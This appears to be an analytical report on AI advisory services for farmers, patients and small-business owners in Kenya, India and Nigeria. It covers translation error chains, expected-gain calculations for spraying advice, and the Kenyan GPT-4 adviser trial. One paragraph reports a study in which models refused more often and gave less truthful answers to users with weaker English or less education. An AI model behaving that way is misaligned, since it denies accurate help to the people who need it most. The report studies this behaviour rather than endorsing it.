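Gikuyu, a Kenyan language with far less digital text, was harder. The team behind FarmerChat and its partners collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers, validated 76 hours of it and trained what was then the best available speech recognition model for the language. Its transcripts were very good, but much less of the meaning survived when the team ran them through a translation model. Collis and colleagues suspect that the cause is the marks Gikuyu writers place over the letters i and u. Gikuyu has no standard spelling, and different models write these marks differently.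 Native speakers can cope with the variation, but the translation models produced substantially different English depending on which marks they received.

### Three steps at 90%

Suppose that speech recognition, translation into English and translation of the reply each preserve the meaning in 90% of calls. If their errors are independent, all three preserve it in about 73% of calls (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In the other 27%, the caller would get an answer to a different question, or a distorted answer to the right one, even if the language model made no mistakes.

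Errors usually aren't independent, because some callers are harder to understand at every step. Suppose 80% of callers speak much like the people in the training recordings, and each step works for them 97% of the time. For the other 20%, who use local crop names or call from noisy places, each step works 62% of the time. The average for each step is still 90%. All three steps succeed in 78% of calls, which is better than if errors were independent, but the success rate is 91% for the first group and 24% for the second. A team that knew only the averages for each step wouldn't know that the service fails in about three-quarters of calls from the second group.

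The figure can also be worse than 73%, because each step is normally tested on clean input, such as correctly spelled text for the translation model. The Gikuyu transcripts were good by a listener's standard but unsuitable for the translation model, so its test score would have overstated how well it could translate them. However, a capable language model can sometimes correct an earlier error. If it receives a question about growing mosquitoes on straw, it may guess that the farmer said mushrooms, or ask.

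Clarifying questions slow down a voice line, because the system has to run the whole chain again for each one. All five teams struggled to bring the delay consistently below 5 seconds for speech. One team cut its average delay by a factor of 25, from around four minutes to just under 10 seconds. At 10 seconds a turn, three clarifying questions add half a minute of silence. The interviews that helped Fitbit users would be much less comfortable on such a line.

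Newer models could remove much of this problem. Some accept speech directly and can reason in Swahili or Hindi without separate translation, which removes steps and shortens the wait. Collis and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were already substantially better at some tasks in some, but not all, languages with little digital text. Rwandan doctors found only a small loss in Kinyarwanda answers, which is also encouraging, although that test used corrected transcripts. For a language such as Gikuyu, progress still depends on someone recording and checking more speech, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for that.

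User surveys may miss the people these systems fail. *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme that its founders intended for farmers with little schooling and few digital skills. In a survey of over 800 users, satisfaction was high, but 30% of respondents had a degree or other higher education. A third said the information was not easy to understand, more commonly farmers with less schooling. Callers the system never understood had little reason to become regular users, so they are unlikely to be in the sample.

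### The same facts in different words

Even when a message contains every relevant fact, the way the user writes it can change the model's answer. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the spelling, tone and other non-clinical features of patients' messages and found that models' treatment recommendations changed too.

Doctors might also respond to tone, so a follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared them with language models. It used clinical cases, some from an online forum where patients ask doctors for advice. GPT-4o rewrote the cases to change the patient's apparent gender, make the message more emotional and colloquial, or make it more hesitant. Ten doctors and five models then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a test or referral. The study counted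 the majority view of three doctors on the original version as correct.

On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with that view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did. With emotional, colloquial wording, its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model, fell by about 16. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, never lost more than 3.6 points, but it had started with the lowest accuracy. Rewording often led the models to recommend unnecessary visits and tests, which would be a serious burden for a patient who lives a day's travel from a clinic.

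Rewriting a message can accidentally change its facts, in which case a changed answer would be reasonable. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority decision stayed the same after the rewriting. Averaged over all types of rewriting, the doctors' accuracy changed by less than 1 point, while GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and two smaller models lost 13 to 14. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), an earlier comparison, also found models more sensitive than clinicians to gender and style. The effect is modest in the strongest of these models, and the large losses were in small, free models that a service can run on its own computers. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

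A model's answers may also depend on who the user seems to be. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three leading models of the time on questions about facts and common misconceptions. The models refused more often and gave more inaccurate or untruthful answers to users with weaker English, less education or an origin outside the United States. There appears to be no direct replication with current models, so the size of the effect today is unknown. A service could easily measure it by sending the same question twice with different signs of schooling and comparing the replies.

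A service could also have a program rewrite each message in plain, standard English before the advice model reads it. That should reduce the influence of spelling and tone, but it adds another step at which a fact can disappear.

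## Advice that assumes money, supplies or services the user lacks

Even when a farmer describes her problem fully and a model interprets it correctly, she may get advice she can't use. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, imagines a Kenyan farmer who sends a chat app a photograph of her maize leaves. The app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a pest whose larvae destroy crops across Africa, and recommends a chemical spray she can't afford.

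Practical advice usually depends on unstated conditions. "Spray for armyworm" assumes that the shop has the product, that you can pay for the whole treatment, and that the maize you save is worth more to you than the money. Leaving these conditions out does little harm where they nearly always hold. Pethe points out that farmers in the United States have federal crop insurance, soil surveys, weather stations and a credit system built for them. Advice written for those farmers can assume all of these, and a model trained on such advice may repeat it to someone who has none of them.

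### Four kinds of assumption

Some advice is based on the wrong local facts, such as which pests are common, when the rains come or how many patients have a disease. Suppose a test gives the right answer for 95% of people with a disease and 95% of people without it. Where 30% of the people tested have the disease, 89% of positive results are correct, so it makes sense to treat everyone who tests positive. Where only 1% have it, 16% of positive results are correct, so most of the people treated under the same rule don't have the disease.

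Other advice assumes supplies or services that the user may not have. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that farmers who use FarmerChat sometimes can't get the exact product it recommends, such as a particular brand of fertiliser. In medicine, a drug may be unavailable, or there may be no hospital that accepts referrals or no laboratory to run tests. In Nigeria, a model's help led health workers to recommend extra tests, which would need such a laboratory.

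Even if the shop has the product, the user may not be able to afford it or bear the loss if it fails. A farmer pays for fertiliser months before she sells the crop. Two neighbours with the same soil and pest can therefore need different advice if one has less money. In India, women farmers are at a disadvantage in owning land and getting credit, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute article *How accurately do the large language models (LLMs) powering chatbots respond*.

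Finally, advice can assume the wrong goal. Rice farmers in one Indian trial, described below, sold an average of 35% of their harvest and probably ate most of the rest. A variety that sells for more but stores badly might suit a farmer who sells everything, but not them.

| Assumption | Example of advice | When it fails | Who has the missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local facts | Sow in the first week of June | The rains are late this year | Weather services, local agronomists |
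| Availability | Confirm with a blood test | The clinic has no laboratory | The clinic or shop |
| Ability to pay or bear risk | Spray twice | The farmer has cash for one spray | The user |
| Goal | Plant the highest-yielding variety | The family wants rice that keeps | The user |

Local documents can correct many wrong facts and some wrong assumptions about supplies. But they don't show how much cash a particular farmer has or what she wants, so the model has to ask her.

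### A treatment that pays only if completed

Akinyi, a hypothetical farmer, finds armyworm in half an acre of maize. An advice system tells her to spray twice, ten days apart, because the second spray kills larvae that hatch after the first. Each spray costs 2,000 shillings. Together they save maize worth 7,000 shillings, so she gains 3,000. If she runs out of money after one spray, the later larvae eat most of the maize that the first spray protected. She then saves maize worth only 500 shillings and loses 1,500.

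Let p be the probability that she completes the treatment. Her expected gain is

3,000p − 1,500(1 − p) = 4,500p − 1,500 shillings,

which is positive only if p is above one third.

Suppose she could instead crush the eggs and larvae by hand, which takes no cash and gains her 600 shillings after allowing for her time. If the system first asks whether she can pay for both sprays, and she answers accurately, it can recommend spraying if she can and crushing if she can't. Her expected gain becomes 3,000p + 600(1 − p).

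| Probability of completing | Gain if the system recommends spraying without asking | Gain if it asks first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 90% | 2,550 | 2,760 |
| 60% | 1,200 | 2,040 |
| 33⅓% | 0 | 1,400 |
| 20% | −600 | 1,080 |

Asking the question adds 2,100(1 − p) shillings, where p is the probability that the farmer will finish. That is 210 shillings for a farmer with a 90% chance of finishing and 1,680 for one with a 20% chance. A developer who tried the system only on farmers with money to spare would conclude that the question mostly wastes their time.

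The expected gain also doesn't show the risk. At 60%, Akinyi gains 1,200 shillings on average if she sprays without being asked, but four times in ten she loses 1,500. If that money was for school fees, she may be right to refuse advice that pays on average. Her answer may also turn out wrong, because she could have 4,000 shillings today and spend half of it on a sick child next week.

The system could partly fix this without asking a question, by giving the full cost and telling her not to start unless she can pay for both sprays. A farmer who already knows she can't would save 1,500 shillings, but she'd still need another way to deal with the armyworm.

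### Telephone advice to rice farmers in Odisha

Two large trials measured the effects of fitting digital advice to local conditions. In both, agronomists wrote the advice and software delivered it, so neither trial tested a language model.

In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested a free telephone service called Ama Krushi with rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha. The service sends recorded messages about once a week. Farmers can also record a question and hear an agronomist's answer within a few days. At registration, the service asks about the farmer's main crops, location and type of land, so it can avoid recommending flood-tolerant seed for high ground or drought-tolerant seed for low ground. It doesn't recommend sowing until enough rain has fallen.

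The service also uses callers' questions to identify new problems. When many farmers in an area ask about the same pest, it sends advice to everyone there. In the first season, only 4% of the farmers who were offered the service submitted a question, so most depended on others to report a problem.

The researchers recruited 13,675 farmers and invited a randomly chosen half to register for the service. They surveyed only the first 5,204 recruits and used satellite images to estimate yields for the whole group. In the surveys, the service raised rice yield per hectare by 1.7% and total harvest by 4.1% over two seasons. In the second season, 21% of farmers without the service lost more than half their rice, and the service reduced that risk by about a tenth.

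The gains came mainly from areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather:

| Weather in the area | Effect of the service |
|---|---|
| Sudden heavy rain that submerged fields, 2021 | Harvest 9.4% higher |
| Too little rain in the growing season, 2022 | Risk of losing more than half the rice down by 5.8 percentage points, or 21% |
| Sudden river flooding, 2022 | Close to zero |

In the areas that the river flooded, 45% of farmers without the service lost more than half their crop. The service had no advance information about the flood. Even a few days' warning might not have helped, because farmers can do little to protect a rice field from a river. But they can reapply fertiliser or treat pests after heavy rain, and they can wait to sow when the rains are late. This fits the idea that advice helps when farmers have something useful to do and the means to do it. The trial didn't test that idea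 directly, because the researchers lacked data on when farmers carried out each practice.

The researchers hadn't designed the trial to compare types of weather, and most of those comparisons were imprecise. The two gains in the table remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, though the harvest result did so only at a lenient threshold. The satellite estimates showed a gain in the first year but none in the second. Cole and colleagues think this is partly because they measured the plots only once, at the start, while farmers changed how much land they planted. Two of the four researchers work for Precision Development, the non-profit that developed the service, and a third sits on its board.

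A larger rice harvest doesn't necessarily raise a farmer's profit. The estimated gain in profit was about 4%, but the interval ran from a loss of 1,493 rupees to a gain of 2,146 rupees. The researchers had calculated in advance that measuring profit precisely would require a survey roughly ten times as large. But the service cost only $0.37 per farmer per year, so even a small gain would cover it.

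### Personal advice from photographs

Advice fitted to a single field might help more than advice fitted to a district. Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer (2024), in *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories*, tested this over three seasons in 100 villages in the Indian state of Haryana and 157 in Kenya. In half the villages, agronomists sent each farmer advice about every two weeks, based on smartphone photographs of the farmer's crop. Farmers in India took their own pictures, while in Kenya a trained farmer in each village took them for the others. In the remaining villages, farmers received standard messages timed from their sowing date.

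Personal advice did not significantly improve farmers' knowledge, use of recommended practices or yields compared with standard advice, nor did it significantly reduce crop damage. Average yields were about 2% lower with personal advice (interval roughly 7% lower to 2% higher). About 44% of farmers who received standard messages thought the advice suited their crop's needs, and the share was almost the same in the villages with personal advice.

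This is partly because many of the personal messages weren't very personal. Of about 22,000 sent in India, fewer than 2% addressed a specific problem in the farmer's field. Nearly half contained no advice and simply told the farmer, for example, that the crop was doing well. Few of the invited Indian farmers enrolled, about 10% in the first season and 27% in the last. The Indian results are therefore better evidence of how hard such a service is to run than of what good personal advice could achieve.

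Kenya provides a better test because around 70% to 80% of invited farmers enrolled for maize, and about 60% of the personal messages about maize addressed a specific problem. Yields there still didn't clearly rise, but the interval ran from about 19% lower to 12% higher, so the trial could have missed a useful gain.

Only around 60% of farmers who reported receiving the messages said they had understood them. In Kenya, the main reason for not understanding was poor literacy. Farmers who read at least a quarter of their messages knew more than similar farmers who didn't, but this comparison is observational, and keen farmers may both read more and know more. The kind of message made no clear difference.

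The photographs also addressed only one of the four kinds of assumption. They showed agronomists the pest and the state of the crop. Unless the farmer told them, the agronomists wouldn't know how much cash she had, what the nearest shop stocked or whether she planned to sell the crop. A farmer could therefore receive an accurate diagnosis for her own field but a treatment she couldn't buy.

### What carries over to language models

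Farmers face almost the same difficulties acting on a language model's message as on any other. A better-written message doesn't give them cash, restock a shop or stop a flood. Tailoring the advice to the crop may not be enough either if the main obstacle is money or reading ability.

But the trial by Ceballos and colleagues doesn't show how well personal advice from a language model would work. Its agronomists sent one message every two weeks, mostly as text. A model can reply in seconds, read the answer aloud and let the farmer ask what a word means or whether there is a cheaper product. These differences address some of the reasons the photograph service disappointed, particularly farmers' limited reading ability.

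The gains in Odisha won't necessarily carry over to language model advice either. Government agronomists there reviewed the advice before it went to thousands of farmers, but a language model writes a new answer for each person, usually with no one checking it first. An error in one reply reaches fewer people but is harder to find.

The two trials used different comparison groups, so their results don't conflict. Farmers in Odisha gained relative to farmers without the service, while those in the photograph trial gained little relative to farmers who already received sensible local messages. Much of the benefit may therefore come from timely general advice with the right local facts, although the trials covered different crops and regions. A service with little money might do better to keep its planting dates correct than to analyze photographs of individual plants.

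### What farmers ask chatbots for

Most of the 2026 evidence on farming chatbots is about whether the advice suits its users, and little of it yet covers harvests. In India and Kenya, IFPRI and Digital Green have been watching farmers use FarmerChat and reviewing its answers. The reviewers check whether each answer is accurate and whether a farmer could afford the recommendation, find the supplies and spare the labour. Rural 21 reports that, in preliminary observations, farmers engaged most with advice that took account of their crop's stage of growth, the local weather and generally available supplies. They also trusted advice more when it matched their own experience, which helps when their experience is right but could lead them to reject a good answer that surprises them.

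Farmers want advice on selling crops as well as growing them. IFPRI's *Selling more rather than growing more* (November 2026) mainly found that farmers value digital advice that helps them sell more rather than grow more. This is consistent with *Try before you buy*, an earlier trial of tailored advice in Nigeria, in which two years of exposure to the advice raised the amount farmers would pay for more of it, particularly for advice on soil fertility and market information. Users also commonly ask FarmerChat when to sell and at what price.

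If crop prices rise in the two months after harvest, a farmer with dry storage may gain more from waiting to sell than from another bag of fertiliser. But she can't wait if she needs cash at harvest to repay a loan. The right advice therefore depends on both her goal and her means, even when every price in the reply is correct. A benchmark that scores only advice on growing crops would not test whether a model accounts for this.

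Services have also begun adapting model output for particular groups. In Kenya, iShamba advises more than 550,000 farmers by text message, voice and WhatsApp. CGIAR's *Mind the gap* describes researchers working with the company in 2025 to refine GPT-5's advice so that it took account of gender, language and culture. Such work may well be needed. *Understanding Farmer Information Ecosystems in Kenya*, by Nganga, Grossi and colleagues, found shortcomings in how well AI-generated advice in four Kenyan counties included women and fitted local culture.

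But better wording can help only the women who use the service. CGIAR reports that Kenyan women are 15% to 25% less likely than men to have access to digital climate advice, partly because fewer own phones and data is expensive. The adaptation work is also about the content of the advice, so it doesn't yet show whether women harvest or earn more as a result.

### Supplying local documents to the model

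Developers usually correct wrong local facts by giving the model local documents. They collect planting guides, pest bulletins and lists of recommended varieties, and split them into short passages. A search program finds the passages closest to each question and adds them to the model's instructions. The model then writes its answer from those passages instead of relying only on what it learned in training. The model doesn't need to be retrained, so a new pest bulletin can take effect the same day.

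IFPRI's *Generative AI for Agriculture (GAIA)* argues that farming advice needs this kind of verified and regularly updated knowledge. The five teams in Kenya and Bihar that Collis and colleagues followed also built their systems on available local farming content. This shows that the approach is practical, but not how much it improves harvests. Measuring that would require a trial that gives some farmers a model with local documents and others the same model without them. The photograph trial didn't make this comparison, because local experts prepared the advice in both groups. The evidence from Odisha supports the approach indirectly, because agronomists there kept their messages up to date with local conditions.

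Local documents can cause problems too. A national guide may recommend a product that shops no longer sell, and the model will then repeat the recommendation with official backing. Guides also tend to describe the best treatment overall rather than the best one a user can buy for 2,000 shillings. Developers could add a cheaper option and a price to each recommendation, but someone has to keep the prices up to date. A service could collect reports of missing supplies from its users, as Ama Krushi does with reports of pests.

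Newer models may need fewer documents for stable facts, such as which pests attack maize in western Kenya, but they will still need outside information about this week's rain or which supplies are in stock today.

Farmers also need people, not only documents, to help them use advice. Researchers at IFPRI argue that many recent AI services offer generic advice and neglect the lead farmers, local groups and field schools through which farmers learn to trust and apply advice. A lead farmer may know that a neighbour can borrow a sprayer, information that no planting guide contains.

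### Asking about means before advising

Asking users what they can afford seems easy, and the medical tests described earlier found that models will ask questions if instructed to, but those questions were about symptoms. None of the farming trials here randomly assigned some users to a system that asks about money, so the case for asking rests more on reasoning like Akinyi's example than on measured results.

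The closest evidence from farming is a randomized trial in northern Nigeria, which tested a tool that was not a language model. The tool gave fertiliser advice fitted to each site, and some of the advice included expected returns. VoxDev's *Customised information improves agricultural extension uptake in Nigeria* (2022) reports that such tools can raise yields by encouraging farmers to use fertiliser. A farmer who sees the likely return can compare it with her savings without revealing them, which helps if she would rather not discuss money with a chatbot.

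A service could ask a few questions at registration, as Ama Krushi does about land, and store the answers. A farmer's answers about whether she owns a sprayer or has a buyer for her maize may change little over a season. Her cash changes from week to week, so the system would need to ask about it again before recommending an expensive treatment. On a slow voice line, it could ask only when a treatment is expensive or does harm if left unfinished.

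Someone also has to pay for these features. In *Try before you buy*, farmers who had not received the tailored advice would pay only about $1 to $2 a year for it. Those who had received it offered more, but still not enough to fully cover the cost of delivery. Companies that sell seed or chemicals might fund a service instead, but they would profit from recommending their own products. Pethe raises the same concern about shopkeepers who advise farmers on what to buy.

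If a farmer can't afford any of the options, a model could refer her to a government farm adviser. But Kenya has only about one adviser for every 5,000 farmers, according to Pethe's figures, so the referral may also depend on a service she can't get.

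## How users choose which advice to follow: the trial with Kenyan business owners

Users rarely have time to try every suggestion on a list, even if they can afford to, so they have to choose. The Kenyan business trial by Otis and colleagues offers the most direct evidence on how they do this. Owners of weaker businesses did worse with an AI adviser than without one, although they asked much the same questions and received much the same answers as owners of stronger businesses.

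### An adviser that offered lists

Starting in May 2023, the researchers recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements that didn't mention AI. Owners had to pass basic attention checks and complete three surveys before entering the trial. The typical participant was 26 years old, had run a business for about a year and had finished college. About two-thirds of participants were men, and the most common trades were food, clothing and farming.

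The researchers then randomly gave 322 owners access to a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and sent the other 318 owners links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. They intended the guides as a placebo, so that both groups would feel they had received help. They cite Mehmood (2024), who tested business training by text message with 4,700 Kenyan owners, as evidence that just sending people training material doesn't change how their businesses perform.

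More than a third of the comparison group already used ChatGPT at least once a week. The trial therefore measured what this adviser added to tools that many owners had already. (The researchers' own summary for managers, MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, says that 80% had never used generative AI, which doesn't fit the figures in their appendix.)

The adviser's instructions were to learn about the business, then offer three to five practical strategies and avoid costly ones. In the two conversations published in full, it almost always listed strategies without first asking about the business. When one owner asked how to increase a cafeteria's returns, it did ask about size, location and competition, but gave five suggestions in the same message. Owners could type a number to learn more about a suggestion. A short introduction warned them that some advice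 might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to use.

### What owners earned

Over the next two months, owners answered four surveys about their revenue and profit in the previous 7 and 30 days. They entered zero if their businesses had closed. About 97% completed every survey.

To combine the four figures into one index, the researchers put them on a common scale:

score = (owner's figure − comparison group's mean) ÷ comparison group's standard deviation

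The comparison group's monthly profit after launch averaged 25,699 shillings. An owner who earned 53,623 shillings in a month, one standard deviation above that average, would score 1 on the profit part of the index. The researchers capped extreme values so that a few large businesses wouldn't dominate the results, and adjusted for how each business had performed before the trial.

Otis and colleagues also split the owners at the median of baseline performance. The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, from their February 2024 draft.

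| Owners | Effect of the adviser | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger half | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Gap between the halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in the journal *Management Science*, puts the gap at over 0.20. Weaker owners did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, and stronger owners "may have benefited by over 15%".

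The weaker owners' loss is smaller than the stronger owners' gain but better established. Revenue and profit vary much more among stronger businesses, so the effect on those businesses is harder to measure. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) is 0.02 for the loss, 0.02 for the gap between the two effects and 0.09 for the gain.

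The researchers registered their plan for the split on 21 August 2023, about two weeks before most owners answered the first follow-up survey. They also registered comparisons by gender and by earlier ChatGPT use, neither of which showed a clear difference. They hadn't expected the adviser to harm anyone. In earlier experiments with narrower tasks, AI had mostly helped weaker workers more. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a trial in Alibaba's customer service, also suggests that AI can narrow gaps between workers.

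The plan allowed four versions of the index, two of which used a transformation similar to a logarithm. Those two gave the weakest results, and the researchers excluded them because the transformation turns a reported zero into an extreme score. This is a good reason, since a week without sales would weigh heavily in the result, but it means the finding depends partly on measuring changes in shillings.

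A second method supports the finding of unequal effects. In Otis and colleagues' mid-2024 draft, a machine learning program sorted owners by how much it predicted they would gain from the adviser. The adviser lowered the index by 0.27 standard deviations in the half predicted to gain less and raised it by 0.35 in the other half, where strong businesses were far more common.

### Questions, answers and changes

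Weaker owners could have done worse because they asked worse questions, received worse answers or acted on the answers differently. The researchers checked each possibility using 4,810 messages to the adviser, its replies, and owners' descriptions of what they had changed in their businesses.

| | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Sent at least one question | 90% | 86% |
| Messages sent (median) | 9 | 8 |
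| Words per question | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Suggestions received (median) | 15 | 15 |
| Words per answer | 168 | 166 |

The topics were similar too. As a finer test, the researchers converted each owner's messages into numbers that represent their meaning, and trained a program to guess which half the owner belonged to. In the mid-2024 draft, the program was right 49.2% of the time from the questions and 48.2% from the answers. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 51.8% of the time. A person reading the conversations would probably also have struggled to tell which owners the adviser was harming.

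Both halves also acted on the advice. If a word appeared in the adviser's answers, the owner was 2.8 percentage points more likely to use it when describing changes to the business, after the researchers accounted for the words in the owner's questions. The difference lay in which changes owners described:

| Description mentions | Weaker, without adviser | Change with adviser | Stronger, without adviser | Change with adviser |
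|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI adviser | 0.6% | +1.8 points | 0.6% | +10.3 points |
| Discounts or advertising | 41.0% | +11.9 points | 54.7% | −4.5 points |

Chance could explain the +1.8 and the −4.5, but probably not the other two changes. Stronger owners with the adviser also used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests that they made more specific changes. One owner began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a way to get power during blackouts. Otis and colleagues conclude that the two halves received similar lists, but weaker owners chose generic price cuts and advertising from them, while stronger owners chose changes that suited their businesses.

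### The same idea on different terms

Some of the published examples show owners carrying out the same idea differently, though none shows two owners who received exactly the same list. An owner in the stronger half, who sold phones, speakers and gas cylinders, introduced free delivery for purchases of 5,000 shillings or more. An owner in the weaker half, who sold toiletries, offered free delivery to any customer within range.

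If each delivery costs 150 shillings and the owner earns 10% of the price of the goods, an order of 5,000 shillings leaves 350 after delivery, while an order of 500 loses 100. The owner with no minimum order wrote that free delivery was working well. It may have been, but the researchers don't report either owner's profit, and free delivery can bring in more orders while losing money on most of them.

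The two full conversations show another difference. One owner from the stronger half, who ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus, received five suggestions, including a more distinctive menu and a loyalty scheme. The owner objected that special dishes would cost more to make and that higher prices would put off low-income customers. The adviser then suggested affordable local ingredients and paper punch cards. When it later recommended asking customers for their opinions, the owner pointed out that many were only passing through. The owner tried a special menu, reported fair returns and asked whether to replace the whole menu. The adviser recommended introducing one dish at a time.

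The adviser also suggested a loyalty scheme to the milk seller, who came from the weaker half and had lost customers after a price rise. The seller asked what else to stock and typed the number for other dairy products. Later, the seller wrote that there was no reliable supplier and that customers didn't like the new products. When the seller reported that yogurt hadn't worked, the adviser didn't ask why and suggested making cheese.

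The fast-food owner objected as well as picking a better item from a list. The objection gave the adviser facts about costs and customers that it hadn't asked for, and the next list was better. These two conversations don't show how common such objections were in either half, because the researchers selected them.

### Can poor choices explain the whole loss?

A mixed list doesn't have to harm people who are bad at choosing. Suppose an adviser sends a shopkeeper these five suggestions, with invented effects on her monthly profit:

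| Suggestion | Effect on profit | Time needed to start |
|---|---|---|
| Cut prices | −8% | None |
| Pay for advertising | −5% | None |
| Write down what sells | +2% | A few days |
| Deliver large orders free | +4% | A week |
| Stock an item that regular customers ask for | +12% | Two weeks |

Shopkeepers who choose a suggestion at random gain 1% on average, while those who choose between the two they can start today lose 6.5%. The weaker Kenyan owners lost money, so either the typical suggestion was bad for businesses like theirs, or they tended to choose the worse ones. Ease may partly explain such choices, since an owner can cut prices without finding a supplier. A developer could reduce the harm without improving anyone's judgement by removing the first two suggestions, since a random choice among the rest would gain 6% on average.

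However, the measured shift towards discounts and advertising seems too small to explain the whole loss. The adviser led an additional 12% of weaker owners to mention them. If those owners ran typical businesses and nobody else in the weaker half lost anything, lowering the average by nearly 10% would have required each of them to lose around 80% of revenue and profit, which no ordinary discount would cause. Owners who would have cut prices anyway may have cut them further, or other suggestions may have cost owners money too.

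Without the adviser, stronger owners mentioned discounts and advertising more often than weaker owners did, so these choices aren't in themselves a sign of poor judgement. The adviser brought weaker owners up to about the same rate. If these changes caused the loss, they must have suited the weaker businesses less or been carried out badly.

The measure is also crude, because the researchers searched for "free", "discount", "offer" and words that begin with "reduc" or "adver". One owner in the comparison group wrote about reducing debts, which the search would count as a discount. Such errors affect both groups, so they don't obviously create the 12-point difference, but they make it harder to tell what the additional owners did.

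### How the explanation changed

The first draft explained the loss differently, as the table shows.

| Version | Weaker half | Stronger half | Gap (standard deviations) | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Roughly 10% worse | Just over 20% better | Not in the abstract | Weaker owners asked about much harder problems |
| February 2024 | About 8% worse | Just over 15% better | 0.27 | Weaker owners asked about harder problems |
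| Mid-2024 | About 8% worse | About 15% better | 0.27 | Owners chose different advice |
| Later preprint | Nearly 10% worse | Perhaps over 15% better | Nearly 0.25 | Owners chose different advice |
| Published | Nearly 10% worse | Perhaps over 15% better | Over 0.20 | Owners chose different advice |

Every version of Otis and colleagues' paper reports a loss for weaker owners and a higher estimate for stronger ones. The stronger owners' gain fell between the first draft and the second, and the wording was more cautious by the later preprint. The changes in the weaker owners' figure mean little, because the February draft gives the same estimate as 8% in its abstract and "nearly 10%" in its text.

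The change of explanation matters more. For the February draft, the researchers wrote two benchmark questions, one from a business in serious trouble and one from a business with few problems, and measured how close each owner's questions came to each. A shoe seller facing bankruptcy scored near the troubled benchmark, and an owner with 20,000 shillings to spend on expansion scored near the other. Stronger owners' questions were 0.22 standard deviations less focused on trouble, but the interval ran from 0.47 less to 0.04 more, which was weak evidence for a central claim. The published appendix no longer includes the measure.

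The newer analysis doesn't rule out the older explanation. Questions about losing customers and about attracting more can fall under the same topic, and a program trained on the messages of fewer than 300 owners could miss a modest difference in how desperate they were. Weaker owners may have faced harder problems and also chosen worse remedies. For example, an owner losing customers to a competitor might understandably cut prices, even if that doesn't help.

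### Judgement, cash and customers

The researchers randomized within each half, and the weaker owners' businesses did worse with the adviser than similar businesses did without it. The loss therefore isn't simply the decline of businesses that were already failing, but poor judgement is only one possible cause.

Differences in how much money owners had could produce the same pattern. An owner with savings can buy a small stock of a new product and try something else if it doesn't sell. An owner without savings may fall back on the discount, like Wanjiru. The February draft raised this possibility, noting that many of the adviser's recommendations were costly to carry out and that the hardest problems often needed capital. Stronger owners may also have had more loyal customers, who would accept a new product or a higher price.

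Lack of basic schooling is a less likely explanation, because 90% of participants had at least started college. But the published appendix doesn't compare education between the halves, and college doesn't necessarily teach someone to calculate a profit margin. To separate these causes, researchers could randomly give some weaker owners cash with the advice, and give others the same advice with the most suitable suggestion marked.

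The short follow-up could also exaggerate the harm. Owners reported profit after all expenses, so spending on new stock or advertising lowered it immediately, while any new customers might come later. Such spending doesn't reduce revenue, which makes up half the index, though revenue can take time to rise.

The figures also rely on what owners remembered and chose to report. Random errors make the estimates less precise but don't favour either group. The greater danger is that owners who were grateful for the adviser overstated their earnings. The guides given to the comparison group would offset this only if that group was equally grateful for them, and it hardly used them. This is a bigger concern for the stronger owners' gain, because they were the ones who mentioned the adviser in their descriptions, and politeness would not lead weaker owners to report lower earnings.

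Better bookkeeping could lower an owner's reported profit without any change in her business. The adviser sometimes recommended keeping records, and an owner who starts writing down expenses may discover that she earns less than she thought. But the surveys showed no clear effect on management practices, which included record keeping, so better bookkeeping probably explains little of the loss.

### Later trials and advisers that narrow the choice

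No one appears to have published a direct replication. In August 2024, Klinger mentioned in *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised* that forthcoming work by Otis had tested an adviser with a different design on similar owners, with "quite different" results. Those results don't seem to have appeared yet. Klinger leads a competing adviser and has an interest in the view that design matters, but the view is reasonable because the Kenyan trial tested only one way of presenting advice, which Klinger compares to brainstorming.

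Klinger's *Worry about external validity* (2024) also questions whether owners who answered a Facebook advertisement and completed three surveys resemble the people an ordinary service would reach. The trial's owners were probably more patient and more comfortable with phones than most small traders. If the weaker owners in the trial lost money, it would be unwise to assume that less educated traders would choose advice better, though they might also use the adviser less.

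Human mentors are a useful comparison because they know the local market. In *Mentors or Teachers?*, Brooks, Donovan and Johnson (2018) paired inexperienced women who ran small businesses in a Kenyan slum with experienced owners from the same community. The inexperienced women's profits rose by 20% on average, but the effect was large early on and faded as the pairs stopped meeting. A formal business class changed the women's practices but not their profits. A mentor who knows which suppliers are cheap and which products sell nearby can rule out most of a textbook's suggestions, whereas the WhatsApp adviser left owners to do this themselves.

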